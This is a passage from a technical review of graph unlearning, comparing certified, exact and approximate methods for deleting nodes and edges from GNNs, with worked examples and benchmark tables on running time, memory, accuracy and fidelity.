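Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, wanted a certificate for models that someone has already trained in the normal way. IDEA computes an influence step and only then adds noise, directly to the edited weights. It handles mixed requests for nodes, edges and features, including a request to delete only some of a person's features. If $\zeta$ is a limit on the distance between the edited and the retrained weights, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of at least

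$$\sigma = \frac{\zeta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

The retrained model has to receive the same noise for the comparison to work.

Dong and colleagues obtain $\zeta$ by adding the length of the step to a bound on the distance from the old weights to the retrained ones. This is a weakness, because $\zeta$ is always larger than the step, and a more accurate influence calculation does not in itself reduce it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the noise on every weight is then more than 4.3 times as large as the whole edit. The same reasoning would certify the old weights without any edit, and with less noise, because there would be no step to add.

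IDEA's limit was nevertheless tighter than CEU's in every case Dong and colleagues tried, with 1% to 10% of the edges deleted.

Dong and colleagues ran IDEA on SGC, GCN, GAT and GIN, but their proof assumes that the error is strongly convex, which is not true of the last three. After deletions, IDEA's F1 score for a GCN was 72.1 on Cora, compared with 76.9 for retraining, and 91.9 on Physics, compared with 92.3. A GIN on Cora lost more, scoring 72.6 against 82.9. An operator who needs the certificate should measure accuracy with the full noise that the theorem requires.

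### ScaleGUN and signed graphs

CGU recomputes the averaged features of the whole graph after every request, which can take longer than the Newton step on a very large graph. ScaleGUN, the method from *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, instead keeps approximate averages and updates them where the graph has changed. The approximation adds error to the gradient residual, and this error counts against the same budget in the proof. The averages must therefore be precise enough to leave some of the budget for deletions, but rough enough to save time.

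*Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* extends the approach to networks whose edges can be positive or negative, for example to represent trust or distrust. To find the affected edges, it starts from the deleted ones and adds any edge that forms a triangle with one already included. This keeps the affected region small but can miss affected edges. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan form a chain without triangles, so deleting Ana's link to Ben would add no other edge to the region, even though the deletion changes the outputs of all four.

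### Why the proofs need convexity

The certificate works because a strongly convex error has one minimum, and a small gradient means that the weights are near it. With CGU's settings and 140 labelled nodes, if the gradient residual is within the budget, the edited weights are at most 0.016 from the optimum that retraining with the same noise vector would reach.

With nonlinear layers there are many minima, and a near-zero gradient is not enough to tell which one retraining would reach. Newton's formula can also move the weight to where the error is higher. If the slope is 4 and the curvature is −2, for example, it moves the weight up by 2. Wu, Shen and colleagues add a positive number to the curvature, which makes the step safe but changes its length. Operators also often stop training before the gradients cancel out, so the derivation's starting assumption is only roughly true.

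Wu, Yang and colleagues note that influence functions are accurate on shallow networks but less so on deep ones, where the curvature around the trained weights can be large. They describe a strict error analysis for deep networks as unexplored. The error bounds are also looser for deep networks, because they must allow for the fastest change in curvature anywhere the weights might go, and curvature can change much faster in a network with several nonlinear layers than in logistic regression.

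For an operator who wants both a nonlinear network and a certificate, Chien and colleagues suggest training a nonlinear feature extractor on public data that nobody will ask to delete, freezing it, and putting a certified linear model on top. Without such data, the operator has to train the extractor with differential privacy, and the final $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then include the extractor's.

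## Linear models whose weights can be recomputed exactly

The Newton step was exact in the example of the mean because that model used squared error. An operator who fits a linear GNN with squared error instead of the usual classification loss can also delete records exactly, without shards or noise.

### Two sums over the labelled nodes

The usual version is ridge regression, which minimises the squared distance between predictions and targets plus a penalty on large weights. In classification, a node's target is 1 for its true class and 0 for every other class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The best weights have a formula:

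$$W = \left(\sum_i h_i h_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\sum_i h_i y_i^\top$$

Here $h_i$ holds the features of labelled node $i$ after averaging over the graph, $y_i$ holds its targets, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Each labelled node adds one term to each sum, so the operator can delete a node by subtracting its two terms and solving again. Logistic regression doesn't allow this, because each node's contribution depends on the weights.

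Suppose three labelled nodes have averaged features 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1, 2 and 6, with no penalty. The sum of squared features is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, the sum of features times targets is 1 + 4 + 18 = 23, and the weight is 23/14, about 1.64. Deleting the third node subtracts 9 from the first sum and 18 from the second, which leaves a weight of 5/5 = 1.

On an ordinary dataset, that would be the retrained weight. On a graph, the third node may have been a neighbour of the second, and deleting it would then lower the second node's averaged feature from 2 to 1.5. The operator would also have to subtract the second node's old terms, 4 and 4, and add its new ones, 2.25 and 3, which gives a weight of 4/3.25, about 1.23. A weight of 1 would still be fitted to a feature that contained the deleted node's data.

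### GraphEditor: take out, recompute, put back

Cong and Mahdavi, in *GraphEditor*, store the inverse matrix from the formula, here called $Q$, together with the weights. When a request arrives, the operator takes out the deleted nodes and every labelled node whose averaged features change. The operator then recomputes the features of the surviving nodes on the new graph and puts those nodes back. Taking out nodes with features $H_r$ and targets $Y_r$ changes the weights to

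$$W' = W - Q H_r^\top\left(I - H_r Q H_r^\top\right)^{-1}\left(Y_r - H_r W\right)$$

A similar formula updates $Q$, and the same formulas with some signs reversed put nodes back. The last bracket is the model's error on the removed nodes. In the example, $Q$ is 1/14 and the error on the third node is 6 − 69/14 = 15/14, so removing that node lowers the weight by 9/14, from 23/14 to 1. The model now fits the second node perfectly, so removing it leaves the weight at 1. Putting it back with a feature of 1.5 raises the weight to 1.23.

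GraphEditor edits the weights of a trained model, but its result is exact. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) lists it with GraphEraser as an exact method.

If a request affects $M$ nodes, and the model has $d$ features and $c$ classes, the update takes on the order of $M^3 + Md^2 + Mdc$ steps, regardless of the size of the graph. Cong and Mahdavi estimate that this is faster than a full solve when $M$ is smaller than $d$. For larger batches, the operator can process the nodes in groups and get the same result.

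The difficulty is that $M$ includes the neighbours. When the features average over $L$ steps, Cong and Mahdavi include every node within $2L$ steps of a deleted node. Including those within $L+1$ steps would be enough, as with Ana and Dan, and the extra nodes add computing time without changing the result. When they deleted 100 nodes from ogbn-arxiv in ten requests, GraphEditor took 3,968 seconds, compared with 961 seconds for an ordinary GCN. They then let each node average over a sample of ten neighbours per step, which cut the time to 6.6 seconds and raised accuracy from 69.8% to 71.4%.

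Most of the saving comes from recomputing features only for the affected nodes, rather than from the matrix formula. In a separate test on ogbn-arxiv, computing the averaged features took 190 seconds and solving for the weights took 0.3 seconds. Deleting ten nodes took about 1.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent preparing the affected nodes' features.

To check the deletions, Cong and Mahdavi gave 100 training nodes an invented class and an extra feature that marked them. The ridge model assigned 70 of them to the invented class before unlearning and assigned none to it afterwards. With an influence-function method, the number fell only from 93 to 53.

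A short round of training with the usual classification loss raised accuracy on ogbn-arxiv to 73.5%, but the trained weights no longer satisfy the ridge formula. To stay exact, the operator has to keep the ridge weights, apply deletions to them, and repeat the extra training on the remaining data. This removes one of GraphEditor's advantages, that the operator needs only the affected nodes.

For nonlinear GNNs, Cong and Mahdavi froze the feature extractor, as Chien and colleagues also suggest, and tested GraphEditor on the final linear layer. They trained the extractor on 90% of the training nodes, which they treated as permanent, and deleted 100 of the remaining training nodes. On four graphs with three architectures, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.0 points below that of a retrained network. On a graph, the extractor must also receive no messages from the deletable nodes during training, or it will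 absorb their features.

### Projector: removing what only the deleted nodes supplied

Cong and Mahdavi (2023), in *Efficiently Forgetting What You Have Learned in Graph Representation Learning via Projection*, use another property of linear models. Each training step adds some multiple of the nodes' original features to the weights, so the final weights are a weighted sum of those features, provided that the starting weights were too. After a deletion, their method, Projector, replaces the weights $w$ with the nearest ones that the remaining nodes' features can produce:

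$$w_p = R R^{\dagger} w, \qquad R = \sum_{i\ \text{remaining}} x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $x_i$ holds node $i$'s original features and $R^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $R$, which exists even when $R$ has no ordinary inverse. Averaging over the graph affects only the multiples, so the operator doesn't have to recompute any neighbour's features.

Suppose the social network also recorded hours of chess, and only Ana played. Nobody else's features could produce a weight on chess, so the projection sets that weight to zero without changing the weight on cycling. Cong and Mahdavi ran a similar test on ogbn-arxiv, adding a feature that marked the deleted nodes. Projector reduced the size of the weights on that feature from 21.7 to 0, while an influence method reduced it only from 29.2 to 14.1.

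But the projection changes nothing if the remaining features can produce every possible weight. In the example with three nodes, features 1 and 2 can produce any single weight, so Projector would keep 23/14 where retraining gives 1.23, and the deleted node's target of 6 would still influence the model. This is likely whenever a graph has many more nodes than features. On Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes and 500 features, Cong and Mahdavi found that no node's features were more than 0.005 away from a combination of the others'. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes and 1,433 features, the largest distance was 0.30.

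They describe the result as "perfect data removal", but it isn't exact unlearning in the sense of matching a retrained model. They prove only a bound on the distance between its weights and the retrained model's.

Projector is fast because its running time depends on the $m$ deleted nodes and not on their neighbours. If the operator has stored the matrix for all nodes and its inverse, an update takes on the order of $m^3$ or $md^2$ steps, whichever is larger, while recomputing everything from the $r$ remaining nodes takes $rd^2 + d^3$. This shortcut relies on a standard identity for updating an inverse, which fails when the deleted nodes' features lie outside the span of the remaining nodes' features, the only case in which the projection changes the weights. The operator then has to recompute the inverse, which is still fast with a few hundred features. Jain and colleagues found that Projector's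 linear GNN was on average 100 times slower to train than a GCN.

### Closed-form classifiers and the locality theorem

Gaur and Sharma, in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, build whole classifiers from closed-form formulas, without gradient training. They choose the model by adjusted homophily, a score that is 1 if neighbours always share a class and about 0 if they share one no more often than chance.

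Above 0.2, they use ridge regression on SGC features and sometimes then smooth the predictions along the edges. Below 0.2, they mostly use a deeper model, LCF-Net. Each layer averages the features over neighbours, fits a ridge regression to the labels, and appends the predictions to the features as new columns. The last step is kernel ridge regression, which classifies a node by its similarity to every labelled node.

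These fits are all deterministic, so solving again without the deleted data is retraining, and the choice of model makes it fast. Gaur and Sharma's locality theorem describes when the operator can do less work. If a ridge model averages over $k$ steps, only nodes within $k$ steps of a change get new features, so the operator can update the two sums from those nodes alone. The computation required is proportional to the number of affected nodes times the square of the number of features.

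The theorem holds only if both ends of a deleted edge count as changed. Two steps from Ana reach only as far as Cleo, but two steps from Ben reach Dan, whose value changes when Ana leaves. If the operator skipped Dan, the weight in the four-friends example would be 0.315 instead of the correct 0.304.

The theorem covers only the first layer of LCF-Net. Deleting a node changes that layer's weights, and so changes the predictions the layer appends for every node. These predictions are inputs to the second layer, so the operator has to solve that layer and all later ones from scratch.

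The kernel step also needs a full solve, because changing a node alters its similarity to all labelled nodes. But when the kernel step is the whole model and few nodes change, the identity behind GraphEditor can update a stored inverse in time that grows with the square of the number of labelled nodes, instead of the cube. Gaur and Sharma therefore go too far in concluding that no faster exact update exists. With LCF-Net layers underneath, the identity doesn't help, since every node's features change.

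### The check on 109 deletions

Gaur and Sharma compared unlearned and retrained weights in 109 configurations: 90 with ridge models on six small graphs, 7 with a kernel model on Amazon-Ratings, and 12 with a ridge model on ogbn-arxiv. The weights matched to within rounding error. On ogbn-arxiv the difference was at most 0.001 in single precision and $10^{-15}$ in double precision, so an operator who updates the same sums many times should use double precision. The predicted classes agreed in 107 configurations, and Gaur and Sharma attribute the other two to ties between classes.

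The match between recomputed and retrained weights assumes that the operator keeps the old settings. Gaur and Sharma use validation data to choose the number of averaging steps and the penalty, and repeating that choice without the deleted records might give different values. Exact deletion also does not prevent an attacker from guessing a deleted link from the remaining graph.

On ogbn-arxiv, the local update took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 40 to 66 for a full solve. It was 34 to 45 times as fast for deleted features, 32 to 35 times for edges and 21 to 23 times for nodes. It was at most 2.4 times as fast for labels alone, and at most 1.26 times as fast for the kernel model on Amazon-Ratings.

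Locality may not be the main reason for these speed-ups. The update took about 2 milliseconds for both 2,000 and 50,000 deleted edges, although more deletions should affect more nodes. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the update was still 4.5 times as fast as a full solve when the deletion affected 97% of the nodes. Some fixed overhead of the full solve probably accounts for part of the difference.

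The saving also matters little to an operator who has a month to respond to a deletion request. Gaur and Sharma put retraining a tuned GCN on ogbn-arxiv at about 30 minutes, so a full solve is already more than 27,000 times as fast.

### What the closed form gives up in accuracy

Gaur and Sharma compared their classifiers with tuned versions of three GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) on 14 benchmarks. The table gives the best of the three for each graph. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for Tolokers, Questions, Minesweeper and ogbn-proteins, where they are AUC × 100.

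| Graph | Adjusted homophily | Closed-form model | Closed form | Best tuned GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.85 | Ridge | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Photo | 0.78 | Ridge | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| Cora | 0.77 | Ridge | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| CS | 0.76 | Ridge | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Pubmed | 0.69 | Ridge | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.67 | Ridge | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| WikiCS | 0.57 | Ridge | 79.9 | 81.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.41 | Kernel | 71.9 | 73.6 |
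| Amazon-Ratings | 0.14 | LCF-Net and kernel | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Tolokers | 0.09 | LCF-Net and kernel | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Questions | 0.02 | Kernel | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Minesweeper | 0.01 | LCF-Net and kernel | 90.6 | 98.2 |
| Roman-empire | −0.05 | LCF-Net and kernel | 83.0 | 91.5 |
| ogbn-proteins | – | Ridge on propagated labels | 74.9 | 85.0 |

On the first seven graphs, where neighbours tend to share a class, ridge regression loses at most 1.4 points and also allows the local update. On ogbn-arxiv, the 71.9% comes from a kernel model without a local update, whereas Gaur and Sharma measured the 21- to 45-fold speed-up on a plain ridge model.

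The largest losses on graphs with low homophily are 7.6 points on Minesweeper and 8.4 on Roman-empire. Gaur and Sharma attribute these losses to depth, because the tuned networks have 9 to 15 layers there. An ordinary two-layer GraphSAGE scored 90.7 on Minesweeper and 83.7 on Roman-empire, almost the same as the closed form.

But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. The LCF-Net in the Minesweeper row already has nine layers, and going from three to nine raised its score only from 90.50 to 90.62. Gradient training adjusts all layers together, so early layers can learn features that are useful to later ones, whereas each LCF-Net layer fits the same labels separately. Gaur and Sharma acknowledge that their method doesn't scale to 9 to 15 layers without accumulating noise.

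The loss is even larger on ogbn-proteins, at 10.1 points. Gaur and Sharma emphasise that their model beats the plain GCN's 72.5 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, but a tuned GAT reaches 85.0.

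## Time, memory and accuracy compared with retraining

Most reported speed-ups come from the methods' developers, and each team chose its own graphs, deletions and retraining procedure. Three groups have since compared many methods side by side. Jain and colleagues mainly deleted nodes, D'Angelo and colleagues deleted edges, and Fan, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGU*, tested three kinds of deletion on three kinds of prediction task.

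### What the three groups tested

Jain and colleagues ran ten methods on seven graphs, from Cora to Reddit, which has 114.6 million edges. By default, they deleted a random 10% of the nodes from a GCN and averaged five runs. They used a 40 GB GPU and stopped any method that took longer than 24 hours. GST ran out of memory on every graph, so they dropped it. They tested the certified methods CGU and ScaleGUN separately because these need special linear models.

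Jain and colleagues' formal definition of a deletion is narrower than Ana's request. It takes the chosen nodes and their labels out of the training set but keeps all features and edges, so the retrained model would still receive Ana's cycling hours through Ben. They also mention building a "residual graph" and removing hubs, so their experiments may have removed more than the definition does.

Fan and colleagues built a library of 16 methods, 37 datasets and 13 types of GNN, and Jain and colleagues took the code for the competing methods from it. In the main tests, Fan and colleagues trained on 80% of the data, deleted 10% of the nodes or edges, and averaged ten runs. They used SGC to classify nodes, GraphSAGE to predict links, and a GCN to classify whole graphs. For whole graphs, they blanked the features of some nodes.

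D'Angelo and colleagues compared six graph methods with nine general ones, such as simply training the old model a little further on the remaining data. They used eight graphs and five types of GNN, and usually deleted 5% of the edges. Instead of choosing edges at random, they took those with the highest or lowest score on a measure called WalkCentrality. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ in a network with $k$ layers, the score is

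$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\left(\mathbf{1}^\top S^t\right)_i\left(S^{k-t-1}\mathbf{1}\right)_j$$

where $S$ is the matrix from the GCN formula and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The score estimates how much message traffic passes through the two ends of the edge. With two layers, it is just the sum of the two nodes' row totals in $S$. Among the four friends, the totals are 0.908 for Ana and 1.075 for both Ben and Cleo, so the Ana–Ben friendship scores 1.98 and the Ben–Cleo friendship 2.15.

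Deleting a high-scoring edge barely changes the representations of the two nodes it connects, because those nodes receive plenty of other messages. On Photo, a graph of products bought together, deleting a low-scoring edge typically moved the representations of its two nodes five times as far as deleting a high-scoring one.

### Timing a deletion

An operator should measure unlearning time from when the request arrives until the new model is ready. This includes removing the records, finding the affected neighbours, loading the data onto the GPU and updating the weights. According to Jain and colleagues, developers often timed only the weight update. The reported times for MEGU exclude the search for affected neighbours, and those for GIF and IDEA also exclude collecting the gradients.

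Retraining and GIF both need preparation, so a fair comparison counts it for both. On ogbn-arxiv, retraining took 9.90 seconds, including 4.89 of preparation, and GIF took 4.79 seconds, including 2.88 of preparation. GIF was therefore about twice as fast. Leaving out only GIF's preparation would have made it look about five times as fast.

The table gives total times for deleting 10% of the nodes, and the memory each method needed on ogbn-arxiv.

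| | Cora (s) | ogbn-arxiv (s) | Reddit (s) | Peak GPU memory, ogbn-arxiv (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.65 | 9.90 | 96.73 | 1,290 |
| Projector | 1.69 | 0.30 | out of memory | 766 |
| GIF | 0.39 | 4.79 | out of memory | 7,940 |
| IDEA | 0.38 | 5.31 | out of memory | 8,264 |
| ETR | 1.65 | 10.81 | 54.86 | 2,406 |
| MEGU | 0.61 | 20.49 | out of memory | 1,754 |
| Cognac | 2.16 | 30.48 | 197.43 | 1,907 |
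| GraphEraser | 22.93 | 116.00 | over 24 hours | 2,125 |
| GNNDelete | 0.60 | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| GUIDE | 77.66 | out of memory | out of memory | – |

On Reddit, only ETR was faster than retraining, but it was slower on all six smaller graphs. GIF and IDEA were faster than retraining on those six but could not run on Reddit, the only graph where retraining took more than ten seconds. Jain and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods are not yet practical for large graphs.

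The absolute time savings are also small. GIF saved a quarter of a second on Cora and five seconds on ogbn-arxiv, and ETR saved 42 seconds on Reddit. Such savings matter only to operators who process each request as it arrives or whose models take hours to train.

Only the total times, which combine preparation and update, are safe to use. Jain and colleagues assign all of MEGU's time on ogbn-arxiv to preparation and 0.00 seconds to the update. But MEGU trains the model for dozens of passes, which must take some time, so they probably counted some of that training as preparation.

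### The retraining baseline

Counting preparation time explains only part of the gap between these results and the developers' own. The retraining times differ far more than the unlearning times. The table compares results for a GCN on Cora.

| Method | Deleted in the developers' test | Developers: retraining | Developers: method | Jain and colleagues: retraining | Jain and colleagues: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
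| MEGU | 10% of training nodes | 14.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.65 s | 0.61 s |
| GIF | 5% of edges | 6.33 s | 0.16 s | 0.65 s | 0.39 s |
| ETR | 5% of nodes | 7.5 s | 0.02 s | 0.65 s | 1.65 s |

MEGU's speed-up of more than 70 times over retraining disappeared in the benchmark, mostly because retraining ran much faster there. MEGU took three times as long as in its developers' test, while retraining took less than a twentieth of the time. Hardware, software and the number of training passes could all have contributed. ETR itself also took about 80 times as long in the benchmark, which a different deletion size can't explain. Operators considering ETR should time it on their own systems before relying on either figure.

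The benchmark may also understate the compute that retraining needs. The retrained GCN that Jain and colleagues used reached 60% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv. Yang and colleagues, who developed ETR, reached 67.5% on the same dataset, and the best tuned GNN in Gaur and Sharma's comparison reached 73.6%. After Cognac deleted a tenth of the nodes, its model scored 68%, eight points more than the retrained GCN. Forgetting data shouldn't improve a model that much, so the GCN was probably undertrained and Cognac's extra training helped it.

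A better-trained model takes longer to retrain. Gaur and Sharma give a training time of about 30 minutes for a tuned GCN on ogbn-arxiv. GIF's running time depends on the size of the network and the graph, not on the original training time, so its advantage over retraining would grow, provided that the larger network still fits in memory. The right baseline is therefore the operator's actual training procedure, run on the same machine as the unlearning method.

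### GraphEraser when a tenth of the nodes leave

GraphEraser was slower than retraining in these tests, even when its preparation time is excluded. Its update took 12.46 seconds on Cora and 55.07 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, while retraining took 0.65 and 9.90 seconds in total. Preparation, which appears to include splitting the graph, accounts for about half of GraphEraser's total time. Excluding it is fair for an operator who already has a shard-based system, because the graph is split only once, before the first training run.

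*Graph Unlearning* reports speed-ups of 4.16 times on Cora and 35.9 times on Physics, which seem to contradict this, but they are averages over single requests that each affected one shard. They also leave out the time spent splitting the graph, which was 3 or 26 seconds on Cora depending on the algorithm.

Jain and colleagues deleted 10% of the nodes at once. With 80% of Cora used for training, that is about 217 papers. If the training data is split into 20 shards, the probability that 217 random deletions all miss a given shard is 0.95 to the power of 217, or about 1 in 70,000, so in practice the operator has to retrain every shard.

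Retraining every shard can take longer than training one model on everything. If retraining one of 20 shards takes 1/4.16 of the full retraining time, retraining all 20 one after another takes 4.8 times as long as full retraining. The same calculation gives 2.8 times for Physics with 100 shards. Both figures are upper estimates because the time for each single request included relearning the weights that combine the shard models, which an operator needs to do only once per batch.

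This does not fully explain why GraphEraser's update on Cora took 19 times as long as retraining. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the code and from the fixed time needed to start many small training runs on a fast GPU. An operator with 20 GPUs could train the shards in parallel and wait only for the slowest one, though the total computation would stay the same.

### Projector's 0.30 seconds

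Projector appears to be the fastest method on ogbn-arxiv, at 0.30 seconds, but it works only on its own linear GNN. Training that model took 11,857 seconds, more than three hours, compared with 10 seconds for the GCN. Jain and colleagues report an average training slowdown of 100 times, but their figures range from 69 times on Cora to more than 1,100 times on ogbn-arxiv.

Each deletion with Projector saves 9.6 seconds over retraining the GCN, so the operator would need over 1,200 rounds of deletions to recover the extra training time. For someone who wants Projector's model anyway, a deletion takes 0.30 seconds instead of another three hours of training. Projector's model was as accurate as the GCN on ogbn-arxiv and less accurate on Cora and Photo. It was more accurate on two graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes, Amazon-Ratings (0.47 against 0.43) and Roman-Empire (0.50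 against 0.41).

Linear models can train quickly, however. Gaur and Sharma solved a ridge regression on ogbn-arxiv in well under a tenth of a second, so the three hours come from Projector's particular model and training procedure.

Projector's running time depends more on the number of features than on the size of the graph. Citeseer has only 3,327 nodes but 3,703 features per node, and a deletion on it took 10.57 seconds, 16 times as long as retraining the GCN.

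### Memory

If a method runs out of GPU memory, its running time can't be compared with that of retraining. On ogbn-arxiv, GIF and IDEA needed more than six times as much memory as retraining because they compute gradients and curvature products for the whole graph at once, whereas training can process a graph in batches. MEGU also processes the whole graph at once, and GNNDelete computes a representation for every edge. Jain and colleagues think most of these methods could use batches in principle, but the existing code doesn't, and for GIF and IDEA batching would reduce accuracy.

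ETR and Cognac could run on Reddit because they support batches. On that graph, retraining used 2,861 MB of memory, ETR 1,539 MB and Cognac 14,464 MB. Jain and colleagues write that ETR is the only method that uses less memory than retraining, but their measurements show this only on Reddit. On the smaller graphs ETR used more than retraining, and on ogbn-arxiv Projector was the method that used less.

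Unlearning can run out of memory on the same machine that trained the model without difficulty. A test on a small sample won't reveal this problem, so peak memory is worth measuring on the full graph before choosing a method.

### Accuracy after deleting nodes

Most methods lost little accuracy when a tenth of the nodes were removed. The table shows results for four of the graphs, with accuracy first and fidelity second in each cell. Fidelity is the share of test nodes for which the unlearned and retrained models predict the same class. Projector's fidelity is measured against its own retrained linear model.

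| | Cora | Photo | Roman-Empire | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained GCN | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| MEGU | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.91 |
| GIF | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.85 |
| IDEA | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| ETR | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.83 |
| Cognac | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
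| GraphEraser | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.90 |
| GUIDE | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.26 / 0.70 | out of memory |
| GNNDelete | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.62 | out of memory |
| Projector | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.98 |

GraphEraser came within three points of retraining on every graph except Roman-Empire, where it scored 0.34 against 0.41 for retraining. Roman-Empire links words by their position and grammar in a text, and neighbours usually belong to different classes. Jain and colleagues also give GraphEraser a score of 0.41 on what seems to be the same test, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But GraphEraser also did worse than retraining on this graph with two other types of GNN, scoring 0.28 against 0.49 with a GAT and 0.36 against 0.44 with a GIN.

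GNNDelete's accuracy on Photo fell to 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the retrained model. The likely reason is that all affected nodes share the same added matrices, and nearly every node is affected on a graph as dense as Photo, which has about 32 neighbours per node. On Citeseer, which has about three neighbours per node, GNNDelete scored 0.76, slightly higher than the retrained model.

Tuning also affects the results. Li and colleagues, who developed MEGU, measured 83.4% for GNNDelete on the Computers graph after deleting 10% of the training nodes, but D'Angelo and colleagues measured 37.9% there after deleting 5% of the edges. The graphs and deletions are similar enough that settings probably explain much of the difference. Jain and colleagues used each method's default settings, and D'Angelo and colleagues used those from the original papers. GNNDelete's developers had mostly tested it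 on link prediction, so their settings may not suit node classification.

### Why accuracy needs fidelity beside it

Accuracy cannot show whether a method deleted anything. Jain and colleagues' original GCN, with no data removed, scored within one point of the retrained model on five of six graphs and four points higher on the sixth, Citeseer.

Two models can also be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. If one model is right on a share $a$ of the test nodes and the other on a share $b$, their fidelity can lie anywhere in the range

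$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{fidelity}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

On Cora, two models with 88% accuracy must agree on at least 76% of the nodes. On Roman-Empire, the retrained model is right 41% of the time and GIF's model 44%. Two models with accuracies this low need not agree on any node. GIF's fidelity there was 0.57, so its predictions differed from the retrained model's on 43% of nodes, although its accuracy was slightly higher.

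By the same formula, GUIDE's fidelity on Photo could be at most 0.92, because its accuracy was 0.85 and the retrained GCN's was 0.93, but the reported fidelity is 0.96. Jain and colleagues may have compared GUIDE with a retrained version of GUIDE instead.

Fidelity compares only the predicted classes, whereas the distance between the models' output scores compares their full outputs. On ogbn-arxiv, the distance to the retrained model was 3.5 for MEGU, 5.0 for GIF and 45.8 for IDEA. IDEA's model mostly predicted the same classes as the retrained model but with very different confidence, probably because of the random noise IDEA adds for its certificate.

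Fidelity scores also need a control. Retraining from a different random start changes some predictions, so even a perfect method would score below 1. If the deleted records had little effect on the model, the unedited model would also score highly. Projector's fidelity of 0.98 to 1.00 may partly reflect this, because its projection changes nothing when the remaining nodes' features can produce the same weights. Jain and colleagues plotted the unedited model's fidelity for Cora but left it out of their tables.

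After a 10% deletion on Cora, the weights from GIF, IDEA and MEGU were all 1.27 away from the retrained weights. The three methods also tied, to two decimal places, on each of the other five graphs. All three probably moved the weights only slightly, since different calculations are unlikely to tie this often by chance, and 1.27 is probably about the distance between two separate training runs.

A useful comparison therefore includes the unedited model, the unlearned model and two models retrained from different random starts. The method has helped if the unlearned model agrees with a retrained model about as often as the two retrained models agree with each other, and more often than the unedited model agrees with a retrained one.

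### Larger and less random deletions

Random deletions are easier to unlearn than many real ones, such as when all the members of one community leave a social network together. Jain and colleagues repeated the Cora test but deleted nodes from particular groups. When they deleted papers with many citations, GNNDelete's fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and Projector's from 0.99 to 0.90. Deleting papers from the second-largest class lowered GraphEraser's fidelity from 0.88 to 0.74. MEGU's fidelity stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 throughout.

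Jain and colleagues also deleted up to 80% of Cora's training nodes. At 80%, the retrained model's accuracy was below 0.2, while the accuracy of MEGU, GIF and IDEA had hardly changed. They suspect that these methods were no longer really forgetting, but the problem may be the retrained model. If the original training set was 80% of Cora, more than 400 labelled papers would have been left after the deletion, about three times as many as Kipf and Welling used to train a GCN on the same graph. The retrained weights were also hundreds of units away from the other models' weights, which suggests that the training run failed. It's worth checking that the retrained model was trained properly before using it to judge other methods.

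Fan and colleagues deleted up to half of the data, and accuracy declined steadily for every method they plotted, most gradually for those that train the model further. They count a slow decline as robustness, but it could equally mean that a method keeps the influence of records it was supposed to remove. Their main table of node-classification results has no row for a retrained model, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

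### Deleting edges

The difference in running time between unlearning and retraining is even harder to see for edge deletions. D'Angelo and colleagues found that on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the fastest methods typically saved less than a second over retraining. A gap that small can come from the hardware or from software startup time. They excluded these graphs from their main results and used larger ones.

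On the larger graphs, accuracy changed little. Retraining a GCN without half of the edges lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 82.3% on DBLP, from 91.0% to 88.1% on Photo, and from 79.7% to 75.2% on Computers. The node features in these graphs are informative enough that the model can often do without many of the links. The GIN on Computers is an exception, but much of the change was probably chance, since its accuracy fell by 17.6 points with 20% of the edges removed and by only 6.1 points with half removed.

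GNNDelete failed here too, although its developers designed it with edges in mind. On Photo, its accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 90.3% for the retrained model. D'Angelo and colleagues also tested it with the GCN trained to predict links instead, the task GNNDelete's developers used most. GNNDelete's AUC on Photo was then 0.75, compared with 0.96 for the original model.

The certified methods were slower than retraining on all five graphs. The table gives the time in seconds to remove 5% of the edges from SGC, a linear model.

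| | Retraining | CEU | CGU | ScaleGUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 18.4 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| Photo | 19.7 | 22.9 | 316 | 3,096 |
| Computers | 35.5 | 69.6 | 247 | 162 |
| Flickr | 56.3 | 78.0 | 1,576 | 3,008 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 38.5 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 71.5 |

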